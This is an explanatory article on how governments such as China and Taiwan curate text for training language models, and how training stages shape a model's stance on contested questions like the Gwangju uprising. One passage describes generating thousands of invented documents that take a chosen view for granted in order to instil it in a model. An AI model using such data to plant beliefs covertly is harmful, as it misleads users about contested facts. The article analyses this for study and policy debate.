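# Government-curated training data and the values of AI models

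## How training text gives a language model its values

Government-curated training data is text that a public body selects for training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A ministry may assemble the text from archives, license it from publishers, or shape it by telling companies what to leave out. The models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from examples that carry opinions along with grammar and facts, so whoever selects the examples has some influence over how a model answers questions on which people disagree.

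South Korea's official answer to the question "Was the Gwangju uprising a riot or a democracy movement?" has reversed since 1980. In May of that year, residents of Gwangju demonstrated against martial law, which the general Chun Doo-hwan had extended to the whole country. Soldiers beat and shot demonstrators. Some residents seized weapons and forced the army out of the city for several days, until troops retook it, leaving hundreds dead or missing. Chun's government called the events a riot and blamed North Korea, without evidence. South Korean law now treats them as a democracy movement. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee approved an amendment that defined them as "a democratization movement", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'5·18 Historical Distortion Punishment Act' Passed by National Assembly Judiciary Committee*. Anyone who spreads false information about the events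 can now go to prison for five years or pay a fine of as much as 50 million won (about $32,400), Herald Business reported.

People still dispute the label. At a forum that the lawmaker Lee Jin-sook hosted in the National Assembly in August 2026, speakers called the events a disturbance and a riot, and the Democratic Party demanded Lee's expulsion, according to Seoul Shinmun's *이진숙 주최 토론회서 “5·18은 소요·폭동” 망언* (2026). Two months later, an appeal court in Daegu acquitted a man whom a lower court had fined for calling the uprising a riot online. The judges held that "riot" can have different meanings and that the man had used it to give a personal opinion, but added that they did not endorse the word, according to Hwang's *Man acquitted over post calling May 18 uprising a 'riot'* (2026). The question thus combines a matter of evidence, whether North Korea took part, with a judgement about what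 to call citizens who took up arms against soldiers. That makes it a contested item, meaning a statement or example in a training set whose truth, wording or moral judgement people publicly dispute.

### One question through three stages

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares it to autocomplete. The model takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word that could follow, and training then adjusts it to give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. A document about Gwangju could be a newspaper page, an encyclopedia entry or a forum post. An invented one might contain this:

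> In May 1980 the citizens of Gwangju rose against martial law. The democracy movement lasted ten days, and families of the dead still gather at the cemetery every spring.

Training on this passage makes "movement" more likely after "The democracy" in similar passages, even though nobody has asked a question and nothing marks the passage as correct. If the same collection holds a military communiqué from 1980, training on it makes "riot" more likely in passages that resemble a communiqué. The model learns both labels and the contexts in which each usually appears. Bowman cites evidence that models can infer what a document's author knows or believes and use that to predict the rest of the document. A model fresh from pre-training therefore has no single answer about Gwangju. It will probably use one label when continuing a memorial speech and the other when continuing a far-right forum thread.

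How often each label appears also matters, and on the web that can change quickly. The Korea Times' *Gwangju Uprising distortions still prevalent despite punishment law* (2026) reports that the May 18 Foundation counted 5,182 online items distorting or disparaging the uprising from February to November 2025, about three times as many as in the same months of 2024. Some newer material is AI-generated. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Distorts South Korea's 5·18 Democratic Movement* (2026) describes fake newspaper articles that present the uprising as a riot led by North Korea. Crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for training sets, can collect such items unless somebody filters them out.

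Pre-training alone makes a poor chatbot. As Bowman explains, the model will try to continue its instructions when a user wants it to follow them, so it might well respond to the Gwangju question by adding "Discuss in 500 words." Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples that changes how a trained model behaves. Each example usually joins a question to an answer that a person or another model has written, and training raises the probability of that answer given that question. An example answer on Gwangju could run:

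> It was a democracy movement. Residents were protesting against martial law, and some took up arms after soldiers fired on crowds. Chun Doo-hwan's government called it a riot, and some politicians still do.

Whoever wrote this chose to open with a verdict, mention the soldiers' gunfire next to the residents' weapons, and give the dissenters half a sentence. Another writer might have given no verdict and set the two descriptions side by side.

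Choices of this kind affect the finished model, as Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* by tracking models' answers during training. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, collected five answers to each question, and estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They averaged these probabilities to measure the model's value on that topic. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the shift was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted models that follow instructions, so example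 answers can teach a model to stay neutral even when nobody intended them to.

Preference data comes last. It consists of pairs or rankings of answers marked as better or worse, and developers use it to train a model towards the preferred kind. A ranked pair on Gwangju could look like this:

| Marked as better | Marked as worse |
|---|---|
| It was a democracy movement, in which citizens resisted martial law. | It was a riot. Armed civilians raided police stations, and the army restored order. |

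One widely used method, direct preference optimization, turns each pair into a quantity that training tries to make small:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The function $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability that the model in training produces an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives that probability before this stage began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developers choose. The quantity has no term for why one answer was ranked above the other, and it shrinks as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with where the model started.

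A model can therefore learn only the difference between a pair's two answers, which in the table is the verdict. If both answers had said "democracy movement" and the preferred one had been shorter, the model would have learned brevity. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in two popular preference datasets differ in length, tone or style, and that training on them barely moved the models' stances. They then built 9,453 pairs whose answers took opposite sides. With supportive answers marked as better, direct preference optimization raised a model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition. Proximal policy optimization, an older method that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, hardly changed the stances set by fine-tuning.

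Bhatia's team did not study pre-training, so their results do not show that fine-tuning is the stage that matters most. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied both stages in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using OLMo 3, a model with open training data. Its main pre-training collection is 4.05 terabytes, its fine-tuning set 3 gigabytes and its preference set 0.8 gigabytes. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all three, by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training collection and 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning set. Across eight policy issues, the model's stances already correlated with those in its pre-training text at 0.92 before any fine-tuning, and with those in the fine-tuning set at 0.96 afterwards. Eight issues is a small sample, and only experiments that alter the text can show that it causes the stances.

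The effects of pre-training may also last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which additional fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pre-training was far more robust. The paper uses this finding to argue for teaching values through documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a method in which researchers generate ordinary-looking documents from a short description of a fact, rule or motivation, then train a model on them between pre-training and fine-tuning. Its experiments used from one million to one billion tokens, or word fragments, of these documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a similar technique with documents that included fictional stories. The technique could turn one sentence about Gwangju into thousands of invented school essays, obituaries and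 travel articles that all take "democracy movement" for granted, without any of them answering the question.

### Values in rules and values in examples

All of these are methods of value specification, the use of rules, examples or rankings to set which values a model's answers should express. A developer could write a rule such as "Call the 1980 events in Gwangju a democracy movement, and explain the dispute if a user asks," or could write no rule and collect answers and rankings that all lean the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from 2023, distinguishes explicit values, set by a written list of principles, from values set implicitly by large-scale human feedback. Anthropic argues that the written version is easier to understand and adjust.

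An outsider can read the Gwangju rule in a few seconds and object to it. Finding the same policy in a set of examples takes far more work. The outsider must first obtain the data, which most AI companies do not publish, as Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, noted in early 2025. They must then find the few relevant items among hundreds of thousands and guess at a pattern that perhaps nobody ever put into words. An annotator who marked the "riot" answer as worse, for example, may have objected to the word, the missing facts or the tone.

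Even full access does not make this easy. Ceron and colleagues had two people label the political stances of 200 training documents. Their agreement averaged 0.66, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and was only 0.48 on financial policy. In a test on news articles, the team's automatic classifier identified only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Someone who read every pair correctly would still need to know the training method, because the same rankings can change a model a lot or hardly at all.

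A model may not learn the written rules it is trained on. Anthropic said in its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, that it uses the constitution to construct synthetic training data, so Claude still learns the rules partly from examples, and that training may not work as intended. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and notes that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Publishing the rules does give readers a standard for judging the model's behaviour. If Claude called the Gwangju uprising a riot, a reader could check the relevant rule to see whether Anthropic had intended that answer.

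### Four ways a government can affect training text

Bowman suggested in 2023 that outside standards bodies could collect views on acceptable behaviour and distil them into constitutions that developers would be encouraged or required to adopt. Governments can also influence the training text, most directly by supplying an official corpus, which is a collection of text that a public body assembles, commissions or approves for training AI models. For Gwangju, it might include court judgments and the reports of official investigations. Besides documents for pre-training, a corpus could include example answers that civil servants write or pairs of answers that they rank. The company training the model usually decides how much of the corpus to use and what to mix with it.

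A government can also set rules on what companies must filter out. Colville reports that China has guidance of this kind, including a non-binding standard that no more than five percent of a source's material should be "illegal". If South Korea extended its ban on false information about the uprising to training sets, companies would have to decide whether each post calling the uprising a "riot" was a false statement of fact or an opinion, a question on which two Korean courts reached opposite conclusions about the same post.

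A government that controls the media can influence training text without any contact with AI developers. State-coordinated media is news that a government scripts or selects for publication, whichever outlet carries it. Chun's government suppressed the press in 1980, and a crawler collecting newspapers from that time would have gathered much of the official version of events. Ceron and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by Waight and colleagues into the influence of Chinese state media on an open training dataset.

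Finally, a government can attach conditions to what it buys. An education ministry ordering a chatbot for schools could require it to use the name set by law for the uprising. The company might comply by changing the training data, but it could also add an instruction to the finished model or block certain answers.

Curation in the strict sense means that a public body decides which text goes into a training set. A government does this when it supplies a corpus or defines the content that companies must filter out, even if the companies apply the rules to each item. Control over the media does not qualify, because the government decides only what people can publish, and the developer still decides what to collect. Conditions in a government purchase contract count only if they specify the training text. If they cover only the model's answers, the company still chooses the text.

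People who accept all this still disagree about who should choose the training text. Some think the state must guarantee a model's values, and others think elected governments should supply national text. Others would let citizens, communities and independent experts decide, and some want governments to keep out. They disagree partly about facts: how much official text changes a model's answers, how well societies have settled similar disputes over school textbooks, whether training sets are similar enough to textbooks for that experience to apply, and whether the public could hold anyone accountable for what a training set contains.

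## The view that the state must guarantee a model's values

This view is government policy in China. Public bodies compile text for companies to train models on, a national standard lists what companies should screen out of their other training data, and regulators review chatbots before the public can use them. Officials and researchers defend the policy with two arguments. The first concerns whose judgements a model absorbs from mostly English text, and the second concerns who has to deal with the consequences.

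### The case for the state

Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT's Chinese in 2023. The chatbot called the basketball player Yao Ming the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States and mixed up *Journey to the West* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, classic novels from different centuries. Pierson and Wang report in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times analysis from August 2026, that the researchers also accused it of "biased commentary about China" and complained that it did not avoid political questions about the country. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT many times since, so it might answer the same questions better today.

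These complaints call for different remedies. A model that mistakes Yao Ming for a woman was probably trained on too little good Chinese text, and more of it would help no matter who chose it. The complaint about political questions is that ChatGPT answered them at all. More novels and sports pages would not fix that, because somebody first has to decide which questions a model should decline and what it should say about the rest.

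The argument that the state must guarantee a model's values begins with the make-up of the web. English accounts for roughly 42 percent of the pages in a recent snapshot of Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers train on, and Chinese for about 4 percent, according to figures gathered with ChatGPT in Cowhig's *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (2026). English text carries the judgements of English-speaking societies. Wu, Shen and colleagues make this point in *C-VARC* (2025) about the datasets that researchers use to teach models everyday morality. The large ones come mostly from Western settings, while ideas of acceptable behaviour depend on a society and its institutions. Analysts told Pierson and Wang that the imbalance makes Western views likely to prevail on human rights and on Taiwan, the self-governed island that Beijing claims.

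Chinese policy treats the values of AI models as a security matter. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in its 2017 AI plan that the technology could help with "maintaining social stability", and the party's idea of comprehensive national security extends to "cultural security" and lately to "AI security", as Colville, Yang and colleagues explain in *Guided Intelligence*. On this reasoning, somebody will choose the text that shapes what hundreds of millions of people hear about their own country, and the state should have the last word because it has to deal with any unrest or loss of trust that follows from a bad choice, while an American company may lose some customers.

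Zheng Lei and Yang Tao of Fudan University in Shanghai make a milder case in the language of public services. In *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, 郑 and 杨 (2026) describe public corpora for AI as a new kind of infrastructure. They say developers should be able to find, obtain, train on and trust the text, which should also be open, widely available, jointly created and legitimate. The comparison is a good argument for public supply, since many companies can use the same corpus and few would pay to build one for everybody. It is a weaker argument for public control of the content, because a corpus, unlike a road, can convey political views, such as a position on Taiwan.

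### The official corpora

A committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association announced the first batch of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus on 20 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* reported that the batch held about 50 billion tokens in 100 million items and that developers could download it after registering and verifying their identity. The Decoder attributed the batch to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The association is separate from the regulator, but it compiles the corpus under the guidance of the party's cyberspace office, which is the same institution as the regulator under another name.

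Fifty billion tokens is 2.5 percent of the two trillion Meta used to pre-train its Llama 2 models. The Decoder judged the batch too small to produce a capable model on its own, but useful as part of a mix of training data or for aligning a model. Later versions are little, if any, larger. Toolnavs' *Chinese Internet corpus resource platform open source data*, an unofficial page on a software directory, lists version 2.0 at about 120 gigabytes and 38 million items.

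The association released version 4.0, which is also 120 gigabytes, in Jinan on 15 September 2026. It compiled the corpus with the national internet emergency centre and six companies, including the search company Baidu, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026). Users still have to register and pass verification before they can download or request the data. A People's Daily report, republished by 网易 as *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), describes the data as new, high-quality, trustworthy and strictly processed. Neither announcement names the newspapers, forums or books in the corpus, or a model that has used it. Baidu and iFlytek are plausible users because both make chatbots.

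How much such a corpus could affect a model depends on the training stage in which a developer uses it. It would be a small part of the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but as fine-tuning data it would be about 40 times the size of the set that Ceron and colleagues examined for OLMo 3.

A collection with a confusingly similar name, CCI4.0-M2, comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* lists 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web pages and 22 terabytes of English ones, so even a Beijing institute assembling text for Chinese developers included about four times as much English as Chinese. An official corpus of 120 gigabytes is too small to reverse that imbalance.

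The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory made WanJuan, a dataset whose name is Chinese for "ten thousand scrolls". Pierson and Wang call it the largest of a handful of Chinese datasets that developers can download free from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code, data and models. It covers history, sports, law, current events, medicine and literature, and its makers aimed to align it with "mainstream Chinese values". The first release, in August 2023, contained more than two terabytes of text, images and video, and the laboratory trained its InternLM models on it. Later parts are in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

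The clearest evidence of large companies using an official corpus concerns Aocang, a science corpus from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Developers are integrating it into ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Ant Group's medical model, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). The academy wants the corpus's first phase to bring together more than 36 billion records and 68 petabytes of research data. Early tests showed better reasoning in ScienceOne, the academy's own model. A company can have good non-political reasons to use an official corpus, and Doubao's use of Aocang is not evidence that official text has changed its political answers.

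### Screening under the national standard

A company that uses none of these corpora still has to take into account a national standard for pre-training and fine-tuning data. China issued the final version in April 2025, but by November translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had seen no public copy of the full text. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) therefore translates the 2024 draft. The figures below come from that draft, and the final standard may differ.

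Suppose a company's crawler picks up a forum post in which a resident accuses city officials of hiding a chemical leak. The company first records the post's web address. If it had bought the post as part of a dataset, it would record the dataset's name and supplier and keep the contract. If a user of its chatbot had written the post, it would record the user's identification number and permission. Text in each language must come from several sources, so a company could not train only on one newspaper.

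Next, the company records the post's source in metadata stored alongside the text. Outsiders could use these provenance records to check a corpus if companies gave them access. The company then looks for risky content using keyword searches, classification models that sort text into categories, and spot checks by people. It must record the result for each item. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it weekly. The classification models must cover all 29 risks, which fall into four groups.

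| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harm to the state's image, false and harmful information | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation, health | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | none set |
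| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | none set |

Companies outside China also try to keep much of this material, including pornography, private data and abuse, out of their training sets. The other categories are harder to apply to the forum post. It could count as false information, a threat to social stability or harm to the image of the state. If the leak happened, the post could also be useful local reporting. The draft names these risks without defining them, so whoever writes the keywords and trains the classifier must decide what they cover.

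Before using the data, the company must take steps to make harmful output less likely, including "adequately" filtering out the items it has flagged. The draft is stricter about fine-tuning examples that another AI model wrote, from which the company must remove all risky content.

The last step is a test in which assessors read at least 4,000 items drawn at random. At least 96 percent must be free of risky content, so a collection with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000 would still pass. Software also checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, with a threshold of 98 percent. Chance alone can move the result from a sample of 4,000 by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. A collection near the limit could therefore pass one draw and fail the next, so a careful company would aim well above the threshold.

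A company can avoid the draft's penalty for leaving in too much risky text by deleting more, since the draft sets no limit on how much harmless or accurate text it may remove. The standard therefore gives the company a reason to delete the post about the leak but no reason to check whether it is true.

To get approval for a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company needs a security assessment as well as clean data. Under rules in force since August 2023, the company must carry out the assessment itself or hire an assessor, and submit the report with its filing to the Cyberspace Administration. The Decoder describes this review as a check on whether the service agrees with the party's political views.

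Separate basic safety requirements from 2024 list more than 30 risks for companies to assess and include guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history, according to CSET, which translated the requirements. They also require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should decline, and no more than 5 percent of a list it should answer. The second list includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

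This fits what Colville and colleagues call information guidance, the party's policy of steering public opinion by choosing what to tell people as well as what to withhold. Their report had funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence campaigns, but the second list supports their account on this point. Companies need a model that gives acceptable answers on politics, and deleting text from the training data cannot teach it to do that.

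### Value data in C-VARC

C-VARC shows how researchers can produce acceptable answers in bulk. Wu and colleagues started with the party's 12 core socialist values. Four describe the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). They divided these into 50 derived values. "Democracy", for example, covers democratic elections and decision-making, and "patriotism" includes maintaining national unity.

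These headings contain 257,609 rules, each pairing an action with a judgement, such as "Surrogacy is unethical" or "Supporting communism is good." A developer can turn a rule into training data by having a language model invent situations where the rule applies, along with the right response to each.

Wu and colleagues took 71,411 of their first 262,089 rules from two English-language collections and had Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model, discard those that did not fit the framework. The same model extracted the other 190,678 from Chinese text, most of it from the web. The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, supplied 8,442 rules, about 3 percent. More than a quarter of the first draft of these "Chinese values" therefore came from English sources, which suggests that much everyday morality is shared across cultures.

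Forty annotators then reviewed 36,000 rules, checking whether each one concerned the listed values, conflicted with the framework, and was complete and properly worded. In their training materials, an example that approved of proposing ideas about paying surrogate mothers was corrected to "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles". The reviewers found only 204 conflicts with the framework. Qwen helped review the remaining rules, using the annotators' decisions as examples.

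Two people read each of the 36,000 rules, and their agreement was above 0.85, compared with 0.66 for political stances in OLMo 3's training documents. But the tasks differ. The C-VARC annotators judged whether a rule fitted an official framework, and two people can agree on that even if one of them thinks the framework is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also asked seven models to choose between responses based on C-VARC and responses based on conflicting rules from the English-language collections. On drugs, the models chose the C-VARC response 99.6 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence about Chinese culture because the conflicting rules included "It's fine to sell drugs." The models differed far more on politics, where the three Chinese models chose the C-VARC response in 80 to 86 percent of cases and the four American ones in 25 to 47 percent. All ten pairs of political rules concerned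 communism, so the gap reflects attitudes to communism rather than to politics in general. The political result for Qwen2.5 may also be unreliable, because it was 39 percent in an earlier version of the paper and is 86 percent in the current one.

The training results matter more to the argument that a state can set a model's values. The team fine-tuned two small models on examples built from the rules and compared them with copies trained on examples built only from the names of the values. On a Chinese test of moral judgement, the models trained on the rules scored higher, by 2.97 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 12.82 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The comparison does not measure how much the models' political answers changed, or whether the effect would last in a large commercial model.

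C-VARC's first author and several co-authors work at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national academy, which answers to the State Council. Others belong to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or to Renmin University, which is also public. The corpus is official in the sense that employees of public bodies assembled it from a list of values that the party wrote. Their jobs do not make it government policy, though, and a ministry or company would have to adopt it before it shaped a chatbot that people use.

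### The plan to 2028 and the export of data

On 8 June 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, published a plan to build high-quality datasets for industry. 新京报's *事关数据赋能人工智能发展 国家层面首次系统部署* (2026) called it the first systematic national effort to use data to advance AI. Pierson and Wang report that the agency wants datasets in more than two dozen fields by the end of 2028. 证券时报's *国家数据局出手 六大行动给AI装上"优质数据引擎"* lists the plan's six lines of action as supply, annotation, quality, applications, management and the release of the data's economic value.

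Most of the fields are industrial, such as manufacturing, self-driving cars and marine technology. Liu Liehong, who heads the agency, defended the policy in economic terms at a press conference in March, saying that "wherever AI develops, high-quality data sets will follow" (World Internet Conference, 2026). By then 26 government departments had helped select 104 pilot cases. One obstacle is that Chinese departments and companies store their data separately and do not share it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Pierson and Wang that removing domestic barriers to data was China's top priority.

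The plan could still affect values, because it reaches the later stages of training. It covers data for pre-training, instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to 证券时报's *国家数据局：面向人工智能应用需求丰富行业高质量数据集建设形态*. The agency also wants to replace cheap manual labelling with annotation by experts, and calls on universities to develop courses in it. An annotation system built to mark up engine faults would also make it cheaper to rank answers about Xinjiang, because people with this training could do both.

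The agency also wants China to share its datasets with the world. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China promised data to help dozens of developing countries build their own AI. Officials present such offers as a matter of fairness. According to Colville and colleagues, Xi Jinping told party officials in April 2025 to help the Global South and so bridge the "global intelligence divide". Colville and colleagues acknowledge that cheap, open Chinese technology is in many ways good for developing countries. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council sees another motive, and told Pierson and Wang that free data helps to tie developers to Chinese technology and makes "the world safer for the party".

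Exporting training data is hard to reconcile with the argument from cultural security. If Chinese users need protection from American judgements in their chatbots, Thai and Korean users could ask for the same protection from Chinese judgements. The Chinese government can correctly reply that nobody has to download WanJuan, and that a Thai developer can remove whatever is unsuitable. But nobody in China had to use ChatGPT either, and the Beijing Institute of Technology researchers still objected to its answers.

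### The party as judge in its own case

The main objection to the Chinese system is that the party decides what counts as bias in text about the party. CSET's translators note that the draft standard uses "safety" to cover both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of party rule. When harm to the state's image is listed as a risk alongside false information, a report of an official's crime can be grounds for deletion whether it is accurate or invented. Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Pierson and Wang that exporting such data would give authoritarian states more power "to dictate a chatbot's values".

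The Gwangju uprising illustrates what a government could do with this power. If Chun Doo-hwan's government had compiled an official corpus in 1980 and screened out whatever harmed the state's image, residents' accounts of soldiers shooting demonstrators would have been among the first texts removed. The government could have defended the deletions as necessary for social stability, and a model trained on the corpus would have repeated the official story with no sign that anything was missing.

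Beijing generally answers outside criticism by saying that no neutral judge exists. Colville and colleagues report that China considers the present international order biased towards Western values, and that its Global Security Initiative, a set of diplomatic principles, leaves each country free to "pursue its own security". Applied to training data, this argument implies that American companies also select text according to their own values, and that a state has at least as good a claim to choose for its own people. On procedure, the head of the association behind the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus described version 4.0 as the joint work of all sectors of society, IT之家 reported.

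The first reply is partly right. OLMo 3's training data leans left, so an American model is not a neutral baseline. But Ceron and colleagues could measure that lean only because the developers had published the data, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the count. Nobody outside the Chinese system can do the same for the text that companies delete under the standard. Bias in both systems doesn't justify exempting either from checking.

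The reply about joint work is weaker. Some of the companies that helped compile version 4.0 make chatbots and must file their models with the Cyberspace Administration, so they are badly placed to insist on including text that the regulator dislikes.

The remaining argument is that the state should choose a model's values because it answers for the consequences. A government that suffers when a chatbot spreads a dangerous rumour has a reason to prevent the rumour, but it has just as strong a reason to suppress a true report that would embarrass it. Responsibility for social stability gives it no incentive to distinguish between them. Voters create that incentive when they can dismiss a government for hiding the truth, which Chinese voters cannot do.

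## The view that elected governments should supply national text

The governments of Taiwan and Britain, which voters can remove, now publish text for training AI models. Supporters of this approach cite the same gaps in web text that officials in Beijing do, but they argue that the state's authority to fill them comes from elections rather than from its responsibility for order.

### The case for public supply

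People in Taiwan write Chinese in traditional characters, while mainland China uses simplified ones. Taiwan's science council estimated in 2024 that simplified Chinese made up at most 2 percent of OpenAI's training data and traditional Chinese less than 0.1 percent, according to a 2025 report by the Control Yuan, the watchdog that investigates Taiwan's government. A researcher at Academia Sinica, the national academy, put Taiwan's share at about 0.02 percent. Both are outsiders' guesses, but either share would be tiny for a society of 23 million people.

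The effects range from trivial to political. BusinessNext's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026) gives examples of what a model with a Taiwanese outlook would avoid, such as reducing the island's food to soup dumplings and bubble tea, using the mainland word for "video", or naming Xi Jinping as head of state. In October 2023, researchers at Academia Sinica withdrew a test model after a dispute over its answers and the mainland Chinese data used to train it. A year later, Chien Lee-feng, an industry adviser to Taiwan's cabinet, warned that every app might soon run on the same two or three models. Chien saw cultural loss as the long-term danger and thought Taiwan was already being overlooked.

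Companies have little reason to license and clean up a county's local histories, because the work costs money and better answers about that county will win a global chatbot few customers. The science council told the Control Yuan that market strategy leads the large developers to train mostly on English, and that their Chinese text is mostly in simplified characters.

Volunteers who share text have faced copyright complaints. A doctoral student at National Taiwan University collected traditional Chinese text from an American open-source site and shared it free of charge. The collection included 140,000 news items from Taiwan's Central News Agency, which filed a criminal complaint in July 2025. According to BusinessNext, the student settled with the agency, apologised and took down the whole collection. A government can avoid such disputes by releasing text it owns and writing a standard licence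 for the rest.

Somebody also has to decide which histories, dictionaries and reports are worth preparing. A foreign company's managers answer to its shareholders for that choice, while a minister answers to a parliament and, eventually, to voters. The argument from electoral mandate holds that a government that can lose power therefore has a better claim to choose on a country's behalf than a company in California or a ruling party that never faces a contested election. A 2024 draft AI act in Taiwan went some way towards writing this idea into law. It would have required the government to improve training data so that the results would sustain the nation's diverse cultural values.

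### Taiwan's training corpus

Taiwan describes its corpus as part of sovereign AI, a state's effort to have AI built on data, computers or models under its own control. The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened the corpus on 24 December 2025 with 600 million tokens in more than 2,000 datasets (*Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!*). By early December 2026 it had grown to 6.5 billion tokens in more than 8,000 datasets (yam News, *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens*, 2026). That is about 0.3 percent of the amount of text Meta used to pre-train Llama 2.

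More than 200 public agencies take part. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan AI Training Corpus* lists the education and culture ministries, the Council of Indigenous Peoples and the Hakka Affairs Council among them. The Hakka are a minority whose language is one of Taiwan's national languages. Their council added about 20 million tokens to the corpus in July 2026, according to the ministry's *MODA’s Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Has Added 20 Million Tokens*.

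| Contributor | Some of the text it supplies |
|---|---|
| Environment ministry | research on water quality, climate and environmental protection |
| Education ministry | dictionaries of Mandarin, Taiwanese and Hakka |
| Culture ministry | records of public art and cultural assets, literary yearbooks |
| Hakka Affairs Council | poetry, language textbooks, test questions, oral transcripts, policy research |
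| City governments | local culture, urban development, reports on their own achievements |
| A public Taiwanese-language television channel | programme transcripts |

The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion tokens, more than half of the corpus, while Hakka text makes up about 0.3 percent. A contest may have encouraged this imbalance. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *115年度臺灣主權AI語料貢獻獎勵活動簡章* (2026) offered a certificate and publicity to the agencies and organisations that contributed the most tokens by the end of October. Officials counted the tokens with OpenAI's software and gave no points for quality or rarity. The environment ministry came first among central agencies, and much of its text must have arrived after the end of August, when the whole corpus held only a little over two billion tokens.

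A government with a mandate to supply national text can still be bad at supplying it. The corpus came after years of failed attempts. In April 2023 the science council began building TAIDE, a language model for Taiwan, and its team had to negotiate for text with one agency after another. The team ended up with 58 public-sector datasets, only two of which were available in full on the government's open-data site. The digital ministry offered about 1,692 datasets, but the team used none of them. Many were presumably tables and lists, like most of the site. The Central News Agency, which the Control Yuan counts as part of the public sector, wanted payment for its articles, while the private news site ETtoday offered its own for free.

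### Who decides what reflects Taiwan

The digital ministry wants text that shows "Taiwan's cultural characteristics and viewpoints". In March 2026 slides for local governments, it applied this phrase to politics, society, the economy, language, history, geography, folklore, plants and animals. The text must be coherent prose in traditional characters, in electronic form, and written and reviewed by people. Almost any report that a Taiwanese agency publishes would qualify.

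The agencies therefore make most of the decisions. Each searches its files for ten types of text, including local histories, annual plans, policy white papers, festival publicity and answers to questions from a citizens' hotline. It then checks that it holds the rights, decides when to release the text, and records a title, description, date and licence. For text already on the open-data site, a platform administrator checks the agency's entry and marks it as suitable if it meets the standard. The procedure, as the ministry describes it, has no step for a historian, a linguist or a member of the public to object that a text is one-sided.

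Copyright also affects the selection. Agencies can release official documents, press releases and out-of-copyright books without permission. Copyright in a work published in an organisation's name expires 50 years after publication, so the books of this kind that agencies can freely release date from 1975 or earlier, when Taiwan was under martial law. An official county history from 1970 would meet the ministry's criteria, since people wrote it and the government of the day reviewed it. To release a critical history of the same county by a living author, an agency would have to negotiate and perhaps pay a fee.

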